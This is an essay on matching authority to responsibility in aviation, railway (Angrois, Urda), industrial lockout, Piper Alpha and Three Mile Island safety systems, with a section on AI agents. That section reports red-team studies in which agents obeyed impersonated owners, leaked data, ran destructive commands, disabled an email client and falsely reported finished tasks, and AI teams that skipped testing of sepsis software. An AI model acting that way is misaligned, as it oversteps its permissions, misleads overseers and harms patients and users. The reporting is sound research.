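MCAS is strong evidence for Charles Billings' principle that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority. In another case, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice in 2008, injuring more than 100 people, when its flight computers acted on false angle-of-attack data. In both cases the pilots were responsible for everyone on board and could see that the aircraft was doing something wrong, but had no simple way to stop the software.

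Others argue that people should not always have final authority, because some emergencies are too fast for a person or happen when nobody is fit to act. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, is an example, though pilots still fly the manoeuvre on most aircraft. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground, and in 2016 it pulled up a jet whose student pilot had lost consciousness. People can also override a machine that is right, as operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling.

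*Flight-envelope protection* goes further because it can override an alert pilot's commands. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, the computers normally limit how steeply the aircraft can bank and prevent the pilot from stalling it. Boeing's 777 instead lets a pilot exceed similar limits by pushing harder on the controls. In the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, the A320's protection let the captain pull the stick fully back just above the water without stalling.

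The evidence on both sides is lopsided because failures are better documented than successes. A crash after a failed override produces a long report, but when a protection prevents a stall, the only record may be a line in a flight recorder. ICAO refers to "numerous actual events" in which TCAS improved safety but gives no rate. Comparing Airbus with Boeing wouldn't settle the matter either, since their aircraft, crews and routes differ in many other ways.

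The quality of the machine's information probably matters more than the general principle. TCAS has one narrow task, for which it measures the other aircraft's distance and gets its altitude from that aircraft's transponder. The A330's protections and MCAS both failed to reject false angle-of-attack data. A protection can also be lost when its data fails, as on Air France 447, where the stall protection dropped out along with the airspeed readings just before the crew needed it. There is therefore a good case for giving a machine the final say when it has better information about the situation than the person, the person has no time to check, and the system can detect its own bad data.

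Billings' principle is still useful as a condition. If engineers give a machine the final decision, they should also reduce what the person answers for, as the TCAS rule does for controllers. Otherwise the person is responsible for a decision they have no authority to change.

### AI agents with several principals

A pilot at Überlingen had two sources of commands, but an AI agent may receive instructions from a provider, a deployer, several users and other agents. It also reads messages from strangers, who are not its principals.

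AI companies publish rules for which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks the company's rules above the developer's instructions, and those above the user's. Text the model merely reads, such as a web page or tool output, has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the companies that deploy Claude, then to users. This order isn't strict, because a deployer may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

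For the refund agent, such rules work roughly like this:

| Source | Message | How the agent should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Do not help with fraud | Outranks everyone else |
| Shop | Pay no more than $500 | Binding within the provider's rules |
| Customer | Refund my coffee machine | A request, within the shop's rules |
| Courier company's agent | The parcel has arrived | Information to check |
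| Stranger's email | Send $480 to this account | Information only |

The table does not include the clerk. A priority rule can rank instructions only after somebody has worked out who sent them, and if a clerk types "hold that refund" into the same chat window as the customer, the model may treat the clerk as another user.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents handle this. They set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own email account, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access. Each also had an *owner*, who configured it and could change its permissions. *Non-owners* could message it by email or on Discord but had no authority over it. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

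The resulting 11 case studies include agents that obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. Some attackers impersonated the owner. The researchers stress that a displayed identity does not prove authority, and ranking the owner above everyone else helps little if a stranger can pass for the owner.

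One agent faced a conflict over keeping information confidential and had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. The agent could no longer use its email, and the information may have survived. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so an owner who relied on the report would not have known there was anything to override.

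The study also describes failed attacks, in which agents refused to help forge emails, rejected manipulation or warned each other about a suspicious request. One successful attack was enough for a case study, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful company would allow, including permission to edit their own instructions. Better models may resist more of these attacks, but even a perfect model can't tell two people apart if both use the same unverified account.

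The published priority rules have another gap compared with the TCAS rule. Under Anthropic's constitution, deployers are expected to take responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms, but Anthropic's instructions outrank theirs. Holding deployers responsible is reasonable for choices they make themselves. But if a provider's rule blocks an urgent refund that the shop has ordered, the shop loses authority over that refund and may still have to answer to the customer. On the aviation model, a party that overrides another should take over responsibility for what follows.

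### When every agent leaves it to another

Agents can also fail together when their orders don't conflict. Psychologists call it *diffusion of responsibility* when people in a group do less about a problem because others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents.

In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, which made the total budget $100,000, and 28 of them had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, for a total of $108,000.

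The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine running on the same model, and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not talk to each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five for two less capable models.

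Teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. A coder could do its own part correctly and leave the failure to someone else. The researchers then checked how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these three behaviours could explain:

| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
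|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (may be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The *safety lead* was one coder responsible for making the whole system safe and allowed to change any file. The safety document set out the system's safety requirements for everyone, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models, and using the lead and the document together was the most reliable.

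Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system and should fix any problem it saw did not reliably help either. Much like the lead, each coder had the duty and authority to act, but shared both with seven others. So matching authority to responsibility may not be enough if nobody in particular is expected to act.

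These results call for some caution. A lower safety score also meant lower costs, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard without showing that it struck the right balance between safety and cost. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model judged their behaviour from the transcripts. The judge had access to the outcome of each run, though it had to support its judgements with quotations.

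The explanation also fit a second task less well, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest here, at three points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on a different task.

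## How railways grant, limit and withdraw permission to move

The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had to choose between two contradictory orders. Railways have spent more than 150 years trying to spare drivers that choice. A train can't swerve, and at high speed it may need kilometres to stop, so a driver who sees another train ahead often can't brake in time. The permission to enter a stretch of track therefore has to be correct before the train gets there.

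### The single-line token

On a single-track line, trains run in both directions over the same rails. Victorian railways gave each section of such a line one wooden or metal staff with the section's name on it. A driver could not enter the section without the staff, so two trains could not meet. But if two trains in a row had to go the same way, the second had to wait for somebody to bring the staff back. Some railways controlled single lines by telegraph instead. In 1874, two trains collided head-on near Norwich after a muddle over telegraph messages, and 25 people died.

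The engineer Edward Tyer then developed the electric tablet. Each end of the section has a machine with a stock of metal discs, or tablets, and a wire connects the two machines:

1. The signaller at one end asks the other for permission to send a train.
2. If the section is empty, the second signaller releases one tablet from the first signaller's machine.
3. Both machines lock, so nobody can take out another tablet.
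4. The driver carries the tablet to the far end, where staff put it into the machine and both machines unlock.

This ensures that only one tablet for the section is out at a time, but a driver can still leave with the wrong tablet, as happened at Abermule in Wales on January 26, 1921. An express was coming from Newtown with the correct tablet for the section between Newtown and Abermule. A slow train arrived at Abermule from the other direction with the tablet for the section it had just left. A trainee went to return that tablet to its machine but handed it to the relief stationmaster on the way. The stationmaster mistook it for the tablet to Newtown and gave it back to the slow train's driver, who left without reading the name on it. The trains collided head-on about a mile away, killing 17 people.

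The tablet machines had worked perfectly. Three people handled the wrong tablet, and any of them could have prevented the accident by reading it. On some other lines, the departure signal stayed locked until someone had taken out the tablet for the section ahead, but Abermule had no such lock. (A software token also lets through whoever presents it, and is much easier to copy.)

### Interlocking

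Interlocking limits which permissions a signaller can grant. In a Victorian signal box, each signal had its own lever, as did each set of points, the movable rails that direct a train between tracks. Metal bars connected the levers so that pulling one blocked others. Where two lines merged, the signaller had to set the points for the left-hand line before clearing its signal, and doing so locked the right-hand signal at stop. A tired signaller could still hold up the wrong train, but could not signal both trains onto the shared track at once.

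Computers have since replaced the bars, and on some lines they also choose the routes. *New form of teamwork*, an article from the European Union Agency for Railways, describes a system that works through a plan of train movements, usually first come, first served. The interlocking allows a train to go only if the safety conditions are met. If data is missing, the signals stay at danger until a person steps in, since "a standing train is a safe train". Air traffic control relies more on people to act, partly because aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

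Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it. If a signaller turns a signal red when a fast train is 300 metres away, the train will run past it. The interlocking therefore keeps the points locked until the train has stopped or enough time has passed for it to stop, often a couple of minutes. However, the interlocking cannot prevent a driver from passing a red signal or taking a curve too fast.

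### Movement authority

Automatic train protection guards against the driver's errors. In the European Train Control System, each train receives a *movement authority*, which is permission to travel as far as a set point, and the speed limits on the way. (The Spanish documents below call the system ERTMS, the name of the wider European programme it belongs to.) The interlocking reserves the route, and trackside equipment sends the authority to the train by radio or through *balises*, small transmitters between the rails.

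A computer on the train then works out where it must start to brake. To slow from speed *v*₁ to *v*₂ at a steady deceleration *a*, a train needs this distance:

(*v*₁² − *v*₂²) / 2*a*

Slowing from 200 to 80 km/h at a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared takes about 2.6 km. If the driver brakes too late, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes.

The control centre can also shorten an authority after granting it. It proposes a nearer stopping point, and the train's computer accepts only if the train can still stop there. The control centre has a separate stop command for emergencies.

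| Device | Who grants permission | What enforces it | How it ends | Who is responsible meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The signallers at both ends | The machines release one token at a time, and people check that it is the right one | Staff return the token to a machine | The driver, for carrying the right token and for speed |
| Interlocked route | The signaller or a route-setting program | The interlocking restrains the signaller, but only obedience to signals restrains the driver | The train clears the route, or the signaller cancels it and a delay passes | The signaller for the choice of route, the driver for signals and speed |
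| Movement authority | The signaller, through the interlocking and control system | The train's own computer, which can brake | The train reaches the end point, or the control centre shortens the authority | The driver for normal driving, the railway for correct data and working equipment |

Under a movement authority, a moment's inattention should lead to braking rather than an accident, but only where the railway has installed the equipment to enforce the authority and left it switched on.

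### The derailment at Angrois

On the evening of July 24, 2013, an express from Madrid was approaching Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain. Renfe, a state company, ran the train, and Adif, a separate state company, ran the track. The line ran straight for more than four kilometres before the Angrois curve, where the speed limit fell from 200 to 80 km/h.

The local investigating court, the Xulgado de Instrución N. 3 de Santiago de Compostela (2018), reconstructed the approach in the order that ended its inquiry:

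| Time | Distance before the curve | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:39:15 | 5.9 km | 199 km/h | The driver, Francisco Garzón, answers a call from the guard |
| 20:39:58 | 3.6 km | 199 km/h | The train passes the signal where Garzón normally began to brake |
| 20:40:01 | 3.4 km | About 200 km/h | It passes a sign telling him to change the mode of the protection system, and he does not respond |
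| 20:40:55 | 0.4 km | – | Garzón speaks his last words on the phone |
| 20:40:56 | 0.35 km | 195 km/h | He realises where he is and applies the emergency brake |
| – | 0 | 191 km/h | The train enters the curve |
| – | 185 m into the curve | 179 km/h | The train derails |

The guard called Garzón on a company phone to ask whether the train could use a different track at Pontedeume, a station much further along the route. The investigating court did not blame Garzón for answering, since a guard might be calling about a fire, but thought such a simple question didn't need a 100-second call.

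Braking from the usual signal would have required only a gentle deceleration of about 0.35 metres per second squared. The recorded speeds imply that the train decelerated at about 0.9 in the curve. At that rate it needed some 1.3 km to slow to the 80 km/h limit, and Garzón had 350 metres. His last chance to brake in time had passed about 17 seconds earlier, while he was still on the phone.

All the signals were green because the track ahead was free. The speed limit was listed in the timetable and in a table of maximum speeds in the cab. The train was using ASFA, an older Spanish system that checks whether the driver responds to signals and stops the train if it passes a red one or goes much over 200 km/h. It did not check whether the train was going too fast for the curve. The train also had a dead man's device, which stops it if the driver faints or leaves the cab, but Garzón was awake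 and at the controls.

The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014) gives excessive speed as the cause and the phone call as a contributory cause. Its recommendations extend beyond the driver's conduct to trackside signs at all large speed reductions, balises that would make trains brake for those reductions, and arrangements to keep calls from distracting drivers.

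### How the curve lost its protection

Two decisions had left only the driver to slow the train for the curve. The original plan extended ERTMS to kilometre 88, beyond the curve, but a redesign ended it near kilometre 80, about four kilometres before the curve. On June 23, 2012, Adif's director of traffic safety, Andrés Cortabitarte, agreed to Renfe's request to run this class of train with ERTMS switched off.

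Renfe wanted ERTMS off because the equipment ran out of memory and failed to read some balises, which stopped trains without cause and made them late, according to Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* The permission was initially for one month, but ERTMS was still off when the train derailed 13 months later. The investigating court found no sign that Adif had assessed the risk of either decision beforehand.

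The curve lay outside the part of the line that ERTMS covered, although many accounts say ERTMS would have prevented the derailment. A court-appointed expert, César Mariñas, testified that the accident would not have happened if ERTMS had been working as far as kilometre 88. That would have meant reversing both the decision to shorten its coverage and the decision to disconnect it. Specialists from Cedex, a public research centre, blamed the disconnection more directly and believed ERTMS would have stopped the train in time. Even with the shorter coverage, ERTMS might have helped, because a driver normally has to acknowledge the change from ERTMS to an older system. Garzón would have had to do this about four kilometres before the curve, in the middle of the call.

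The contractors who built the signalling had identified the danger of derailment and chosen ERTMS to reduce it, as Crónica Económica reports from the 2024 judgment. They warned Adif that if trains ran on ASFA alone, the danger would remain and the driver alone would have to avoid it, so Adif knew, or should have known, that the responsibility would fall to the driver.

### Which speed and how many deaths

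Most of the published speeds are correct but refer to different moments. The train was travelling at 195 km/h when the emergency brake was applied, 191 km/h at the start of the curve and 179 km/h when it derailed. The figure of 176 km/h in reports of the 2024 judgment seems to be a speed at which derailment was certain, rather than a reading from the train. RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026) gives 220 km/h, which conflicts with both official documents. That figure may come from the maximum speed of this class of train on Spain's broad-gauge lines.

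The accident commission and the investigating court counted 80 deaths. The trial judge counted 79 because she found that one passenger had died weeks later of a serious illness, not of his injuries (Pinedo, *Train driver, safety official convicted over Spain's worst train crash in decades*). His relatives still received compensation because the crash had injured him.

### Two convictions and one acquittal

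Investigators looked into more than 20 people, but only Garzón and Cortabitarte stood trial. On July 26, 2024, Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both of manslaughter by gross negligence and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. She attributed the accident to Garzón's distraction and to the lack of any protection on the track if he failed to slow down. Cortabitarte had certified the line as safe although the contractors had identified the danger.

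On January 23, 2026, the provincial court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte and upheld Garzón's sentence. Bustos (2026), in *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash*, calls the acquittal unanimous, but the same article mentions a dissenting opinion. Bustos's later account gives a majority of two to one, so the court was not unanimous. The two judges in the majority had three main reasons:

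- No Spanish or European rule in 2011 clearly required a further risk study. Cortabitarte had followed the normal procedure, and the rules of the time accepted leaving this risk to the driver.
- Nobody had proved causation. The prosecution had to show with near certainty that a study would have led Adif to restore ERTMS and that this would have prevented the crash.
- The court had to judge the decisions by what people knew in 2011, without the benefit of hindsight.

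The third judge, Marta Canales Gantes, argued that European technical standards did require an assessment before the line opened. Cortabitarte had signed the safety certificate without checking that the line met them, and had then authorised the disconnection. In her view, this put the entire burden on the driver.

The causation requirement is very hard to meet for an official who failed to do something. Suppose there was a 90% chance that a study would have recommended protection for the curve, a 90% chance that Adif would have installed it, and a 90% chance that it would have worked. The chance that all three would have happened is about 73%, which is far from near certainty. Garzón's mistake was only one step away from the derailment. A court that requires near certainty will therefore tend to convict the last person in the chain, even if the judges have no wish to protect managers. (Four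 months later, the Paris appeal court convicted two companies over Air France 447 on a more indirect chain of causes.)

Adif's structure probably made this worse. Several judges complained during the investigation that the "complexity" and "fragmentation" of Adif's organisation and of the railway rules made it hard to establish who was responsible, according to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026). Adif's insurer also won its appeal, while Renfe's insurer must pay the victims more than €22 million.

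No further appeal is possible, but Garzón has not gone to prison. The prosecutor and the trial judge both supported a partial pardon in September 2026 (esRadio, *La juez del accidente del Alvia informa a favor del indulto*, 2026). In October the judge suspended the sentence until the government decides on the pardon (González, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026). A victims' group lamented that after 13 years nobody was responsible.

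### More responsibility with the same ability

When the railway switched off ERTMS, it removed a technical limit and relied on Garzón to observe the speed limit unaided. This changed what he answered for, but it did not give him better information, more time or a longer attention span.

One can still reasonably argue that Garzón was at fault, because he knew the curve, had a fixed place to start braking, and could have told the guard to call back later. The investigating court stressed that he had made 59 trips on the line, all with ASFA. The signs and signals had been the same on those trips and nothing had gone wrong, so the court concluded that the difference was his negligence.

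However, those 59 safe trips are weak evidence about the system. By the 3/*n* rule, they are compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 20, and only some of them can have approached the curve from the fast side. After the crash, Adif found more than 300 places on its network with significant changes in permitted speed, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024). If 20 trains a day pass each place, there are about 2.2 million passes a year. Drivers who miss a braking point once in a million passes would still miss about two a year. Most of these errors would do no harm, but a railway with no second barrier relies on them being harmless.

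Even if Garzón was negligent, Adif could still have left too much to him. A court could punish him because he knew his duty, but punishing him does not protect the next driver who takes a call at the wrong moment.

The refund shop could easily repeat Adif's mistake. Suppose it has installed the interlock that ties refunds to the warehouse scan, but the scanner keeps failing and honest customers complain. A manager switches the check off for a month and tells the clerk to be careful. The clerk now answers for every false claim the check used to stop, with no more time or information than before. If the shop has to switch the check off, it should also lower the agent's payment limit and set an expiry date for the permission to work without the check.

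### Urda, 2026

On October 28, 2026, Spain had another accident after automatic protection stopped working, this time because of a fault. LZB, the protection system on the Madrid–Seville high-speed line, failed at 8:31 near Urda, in Toledo province. Trains then ran on lineside signals, while the control centre and drivers exchanged written messages, according to *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026). At 8:53 a Renfe express hit the back of a stationary Iryo train at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h. The provisional toll was 69 dead and more than 200 injured.

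The control centre had sent the express its authorisation at 8:36. Spain's transport minister called the order to continue at normal speed "inexplicable". Another driver received a similar incorrect order that morning and refused it (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*). A person can therefore be a useful last barrier, but the passengers' safety then depends on which driver receives the order.

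In 2024, after an earlier incident, Spain's accident commission warned that controllers were a barrier "liable to fail" and asked for technical measures, according to El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026). Diario de Navarra's *La CIAF exigió sin éxito a Adif en julio* (2026) reports that the commission warned in July 2026 that protection against certain collisions "depends completely on the human factor". The investigators have not reached conclusions about Urda and are also examining the LZB failure and the controllers' working conditions. But permission by message is roughly the method that failed near Norwich in 1874, when trains were much slower.

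### Trains without drivers

On a driverless metro, computers drive each train within its movement authority, so nobody on board can miss a braking point. Control-room staff supervise many trains at once. The driver's other duties pass to different people. Designers of fences and platform doors have to keep the track clear, and maintenance staff have to find faults that a driver might have heard or felt. A control-room operator could end up in Garzón's position if the company expects them to catch every fault from a screen.

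On June 1, 2019, a driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen people. The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a break in the wire that carried the direction command to the motors. Without a new command, the motor controls kept the direction of the previous trip.

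A driver would probably have noticed the mistake at once, so removing the driver also removed a chance to recover. But with no distracted driver to blame, investigators had to ask why the wire broke and why engineers had let the motors run without a valid direction command. The people who made those design decisions had the time and authority to choose differently, which Garzón did not have in the last 350 metres before the curve.

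## How industrial plants stop people and machines from exceeding their permission

Factories, like railways, need to control when machines are allowed to move, because a colleague or a control program may start a machine while someone is reaching into it to clean or repair it. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), in which the US workplace safety regulator set out its reasons for a new rule, describes several such deaths. In two of them, another worker set the machine moving by accident. One hit the wrong switch while a trainee was cleaning a flour mixer. The other was dusting a control room and knocked a switch that closed the door of an asphalt mixer on a colleague's head.

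### A lock for each worker

The rule made a procedure called *lockout* compulsory in factories and many other workplaces. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. The worker finds out which forms of energy drive the machine and how to control each one.
2. Someone shuts the machine down in the normal way.
3. The worker cuts it off from every energy source, for instance by opening a circuit breaker or closing a valve.
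4. The worker fits a lock that holds the breaker or valve in the off position and shows whose lock it is.
5. The worker releases any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe or the spin of a flywheel.
6. The worker checks that the machine really is dead, and only then starts the job.

Push buttons and selector switches don't count as isolation. They only send a signal to the control circuit, and another switch or a fault can send a different one. In one fatal accident, a supervisor started a mixer from a remote panel while an employee was inside cleaning it. The supervisor had assumed that a small switch on the mixer would keep it from running.

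Normally, only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it, and only after checking that tools and people are clear. If that worker has gone home, the employer may take the lock off under a written procedure. The employer must confirm that the worker has left the site, try to reach them, and make sure they know the lock is off before they start work there again.

This unusual arrangement gives the veto to the person who would be hurt. A maintenance worker may rank low in the factory, but even a manager who is losing money every minute can't run the machine while that worker's lock is on. This makes sense because the worker knows best whether their arm is in the machine. The lock can keep the machine off but can't start it. The worker also stays safe if everyone does nothing, whereas the refund clerk has to act within ten minutes to prevent harm.

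When a crew works on one machine, each member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device. The machine stays off until every member has removed their lock, so forgetting to remove one delays the restart rather than endangering anyone.

Some older equipment cannot take a lock, so the employer hangs a tag on it with a warning such as "Do Not Operate". OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security".

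### How well lockout works

OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year. In its 2000 review, OSHA credited the rule with reducing deaths from unexpected machine start-ups in car and steel plants by 20 to 55 percent, according to EHS Today's *Groups* (2000). That estimate covers only two industries, and some of the fall might have happened anyway as plants modernised. OSHA (2000) also noted that the rule was generally among the five rules employers were most often caught breaking.

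*Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) analyzes summaries of 592 fatal accidents between 1984 and 1997. In 59%, nobody had tried to lock out the machine, and in another 9% probably nobody had. In 5%, an attempted lockout failed because of human error. Only seven accidents, or 1.2%, resulted from a mechanical failure after workers had used lockout procedures. The summaries of the remaining quarter were unclear.

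Lockout therefore seems to fail mainly because people don't use it. But the 1.2% doesn't measure how often locks fail, because nobody counted the jobs in which workers locked out a machine and weren't hurt.

The share of accidents with definitely no attempt at lockout fell only slightly, from 59.6% before the rule took effect in 1990 to 57.2% after. But this share is a poor measure of compliance, so the study's small change is compatible with either no improvement or a substantial one. Suppose that working without a lock is 50 times as dangerous as working with one. If workers lock out half of all jobs, about 98% of deaths happen on the unlocked ones. If they start locking out 70% of jobs, deaths fall by 38%, but unlocked jobs still account for 96% of the remaining deaths.

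Missing hardware explains little of the non-compliance with lockout rules, at least in small firms. Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2016), in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, audited machines at 160 small metalworking businesses. About 88% of the machines had a power switch that could take a lock, but the businesses scored only 8% for having complete lockout procedures. After a year of visits from safety consultants, the score had risen to only 33%, and some of that gain may have had other causes, because the study had no control group.

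### The permit to work

A lock can keep a pump off, but workers can't tell from the lock why the pump is off or what other equipment nearby has been taken apart. Plants with many hazardous jobs under way at once therefore also use a *permit to work*. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes this as a document that states exactly what work a crew will do and when, and which parts of the plant are safe.

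A permit might allow two named fitters to replace a seal on pump 12 between 8:00 and 16:00, with two specified valves closed and no welding nearby. A responsible person assesses the job and checks safety at each stage, and the fitters sign to show they understand the risks. When they finish, they formally hand the pump back to the operators. If they can't finish in one shift, they must leave the pump in a safe state with clear instructions for the next shift.

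HSE warns that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe". A permit works only if the right people read it, which did not happen on Piper Alpha.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by the company Occidental. It exploded on July 6, 1988. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, and so did two rescuers. Little physical evidence survived, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry relied on witnesses and experts to find the most likely cause. The sequence below follows summaries by the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) and the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018):

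1. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid. Pump B was running, and pump A was switched off and isolated for maintenance.
2. Pump A had two permits. One covered repairs to the pump, and the other covered testing its relief valve, which protects the pump from excess pressure.
3. Fitters removed the valve and covered the open pipe with a metal plate, which they did not fasten tightly.
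4. The valve was ready to go back that evening, but no lifting equipment was available. The supervisor suspended the permit until morning and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how things stood.
5. At the shift handover, the outgoing crew mentioned the pump repair but not the missing valve. The logs did not mention the valve either.
6. About three and a half hours later, pump B failed and would not restart. The operators knew only about the repair permit, and the main overhaul had not begun, so they restored power to pump A and started it.
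7. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded.

As little as 30 kg may have escaped, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. The operators could not easily have seen the gap, because the pumps and their relief valves were on different levels of the platform.

The valve permit correctly showed that the job was unfinished, but it didn't refer to the pump permit, and the two were probably in different offices. An operator who looked up pump A could find one permit and reasonably think it was the only one. HSE now advises plants to link related permits and display them together.

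A personal lock would probably have helped more than better filing. Pump A's power was already off, but the control room could restore it without the agreement of the people whose work was unfinished. If the valve crew had left their own lock on the breaker overnight, the operators would have had to find out whose it was and why it was there. With production at risk, they might still have cut the lock off, but they would almost certainly have known they were overriding someone's protection.

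The inquiry found that people on the platform had "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure. Signatures and gas test results were often missing. Operators often signed off jobs without visiting the site, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person. A safety operator monitored the system but reported no problems, so managers assumed there were none, although a senior technician had raised concerns at headquarters earlier that year. The permit system had also broken down in an earlier fatal accident for which a court had fined Occidental, as the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

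Neighbouring platforms made the Piper Alpha fire worse by continuing to send oil and gas through the connecting pipelines. Their managers knew something was wrong but expected to hear from Piper Alpha's crew if they needed to stop. The explosion had cut the platform's communications, and 30 to 60 minutes passed before the neighbouring platforms shut down. A rule to treat silence as a signal to stop would have worked better, even though a broken radio would sometimes halt production.

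### Separate safety systems

Permits and locks mostly restrain people, but plants also have to restrain the computers that run production. A control system might keep a tank about 70% full by adjusting a pump. A separate safety system closes the inlet valve if its own sensor shows that the tank is 95% full, whatever the control system or the operator commands. The safety system can stop the process but cannot run it, and operators normally cannot change its settings from the screens they use for production.

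Engineers give the safety system its own sensor, computer and valve because, if the systems shared parts, one failed part could disable both. Suppose the control system would overfill a tank once every ten years, and the safety system fails to stop it one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. But if both systems read the same level sensor, and that sensor causes a tenth of the control failures, the safety system cannot catch those failures and the tank overflows about once in 92 years. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because the false vane reading that triggered MCAS also set off misleading warnings for the pilots who had to correct it.

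A separate system costs more, needs regular testing and sometimes shuts down a healthy plant because of a faulty sensor. Technicians also have to switch off parts of it for tests and repairs. A well-run plant treats each *bypass* as a temporary permission:

1. A technician asks to bypass one named protection, and gives a reason and an end time.
2. Someone who understands the hazard, and who is preferably not responsible for that day's output, approves it.
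3. The crew puts a substitute in place, such as a worker who watches the tank and can stop the pump.
4. The control room displays the bypass for as long as it lasts, and each shift tells the next about it.
5. At the end time, the technician restores the protection and tests it. Keeping it off for longer requires a new approval.

A bypass needs an end time because a forgotten one can add much more risk than a short, planned one. A protection that fails on one occasion in 100 is in effect missing 1% of the time. Bypassing it for eight hours a month adds 1.1 percentage points, which roughly doubles the risk. Forgetting to restore it for 30 days adds 8.2 points over the year, which makes the risk about nine times as high as with no bypass. At Angrois, a one-month permission to run without ERTMS was still in use after 13 months.

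Piper Alpha had a badly designed bypass as well as a failed permit. Its diesel fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual because divers were in the water. The purpose was reasonable, but someone now had to reach the pumps to start them, and after the explosion the fire made that impossible. Occidental's policy did not require the practice, and a 1983 audit had recommended ending it. Working pumps might not have saved the platform anyway, because tests two months before the explosion had found about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module blocked.

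### Three Mile Island

The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had the authority to turn down a safety system, and on March 28, 1979, they used it at the wrong time. The reactor's cooling water had overheated after the supply to the steam generators failed:

1. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as its designers intended, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape.
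2. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed.
3. About two minutes after the turbine stopped, emergency pumps automatically began to inject water into the reactor.
4. The operators cut back the injection because a gauge showed plenty of water in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure.
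5. The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

The gauge showed the water level in the pressurizer, but the operators needed to know whether water covered the core. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level there could rise even as the reactor lost coolant.

An operator also missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the emergency supply to the steam generators, and eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves. A yellow maintenance tag for another piece of equipment covered one of the lights, according to the official report quoted by Physics Today. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room, so one more was unlikely to stand out. The plant had no systematic check of its valves when shifts changed.

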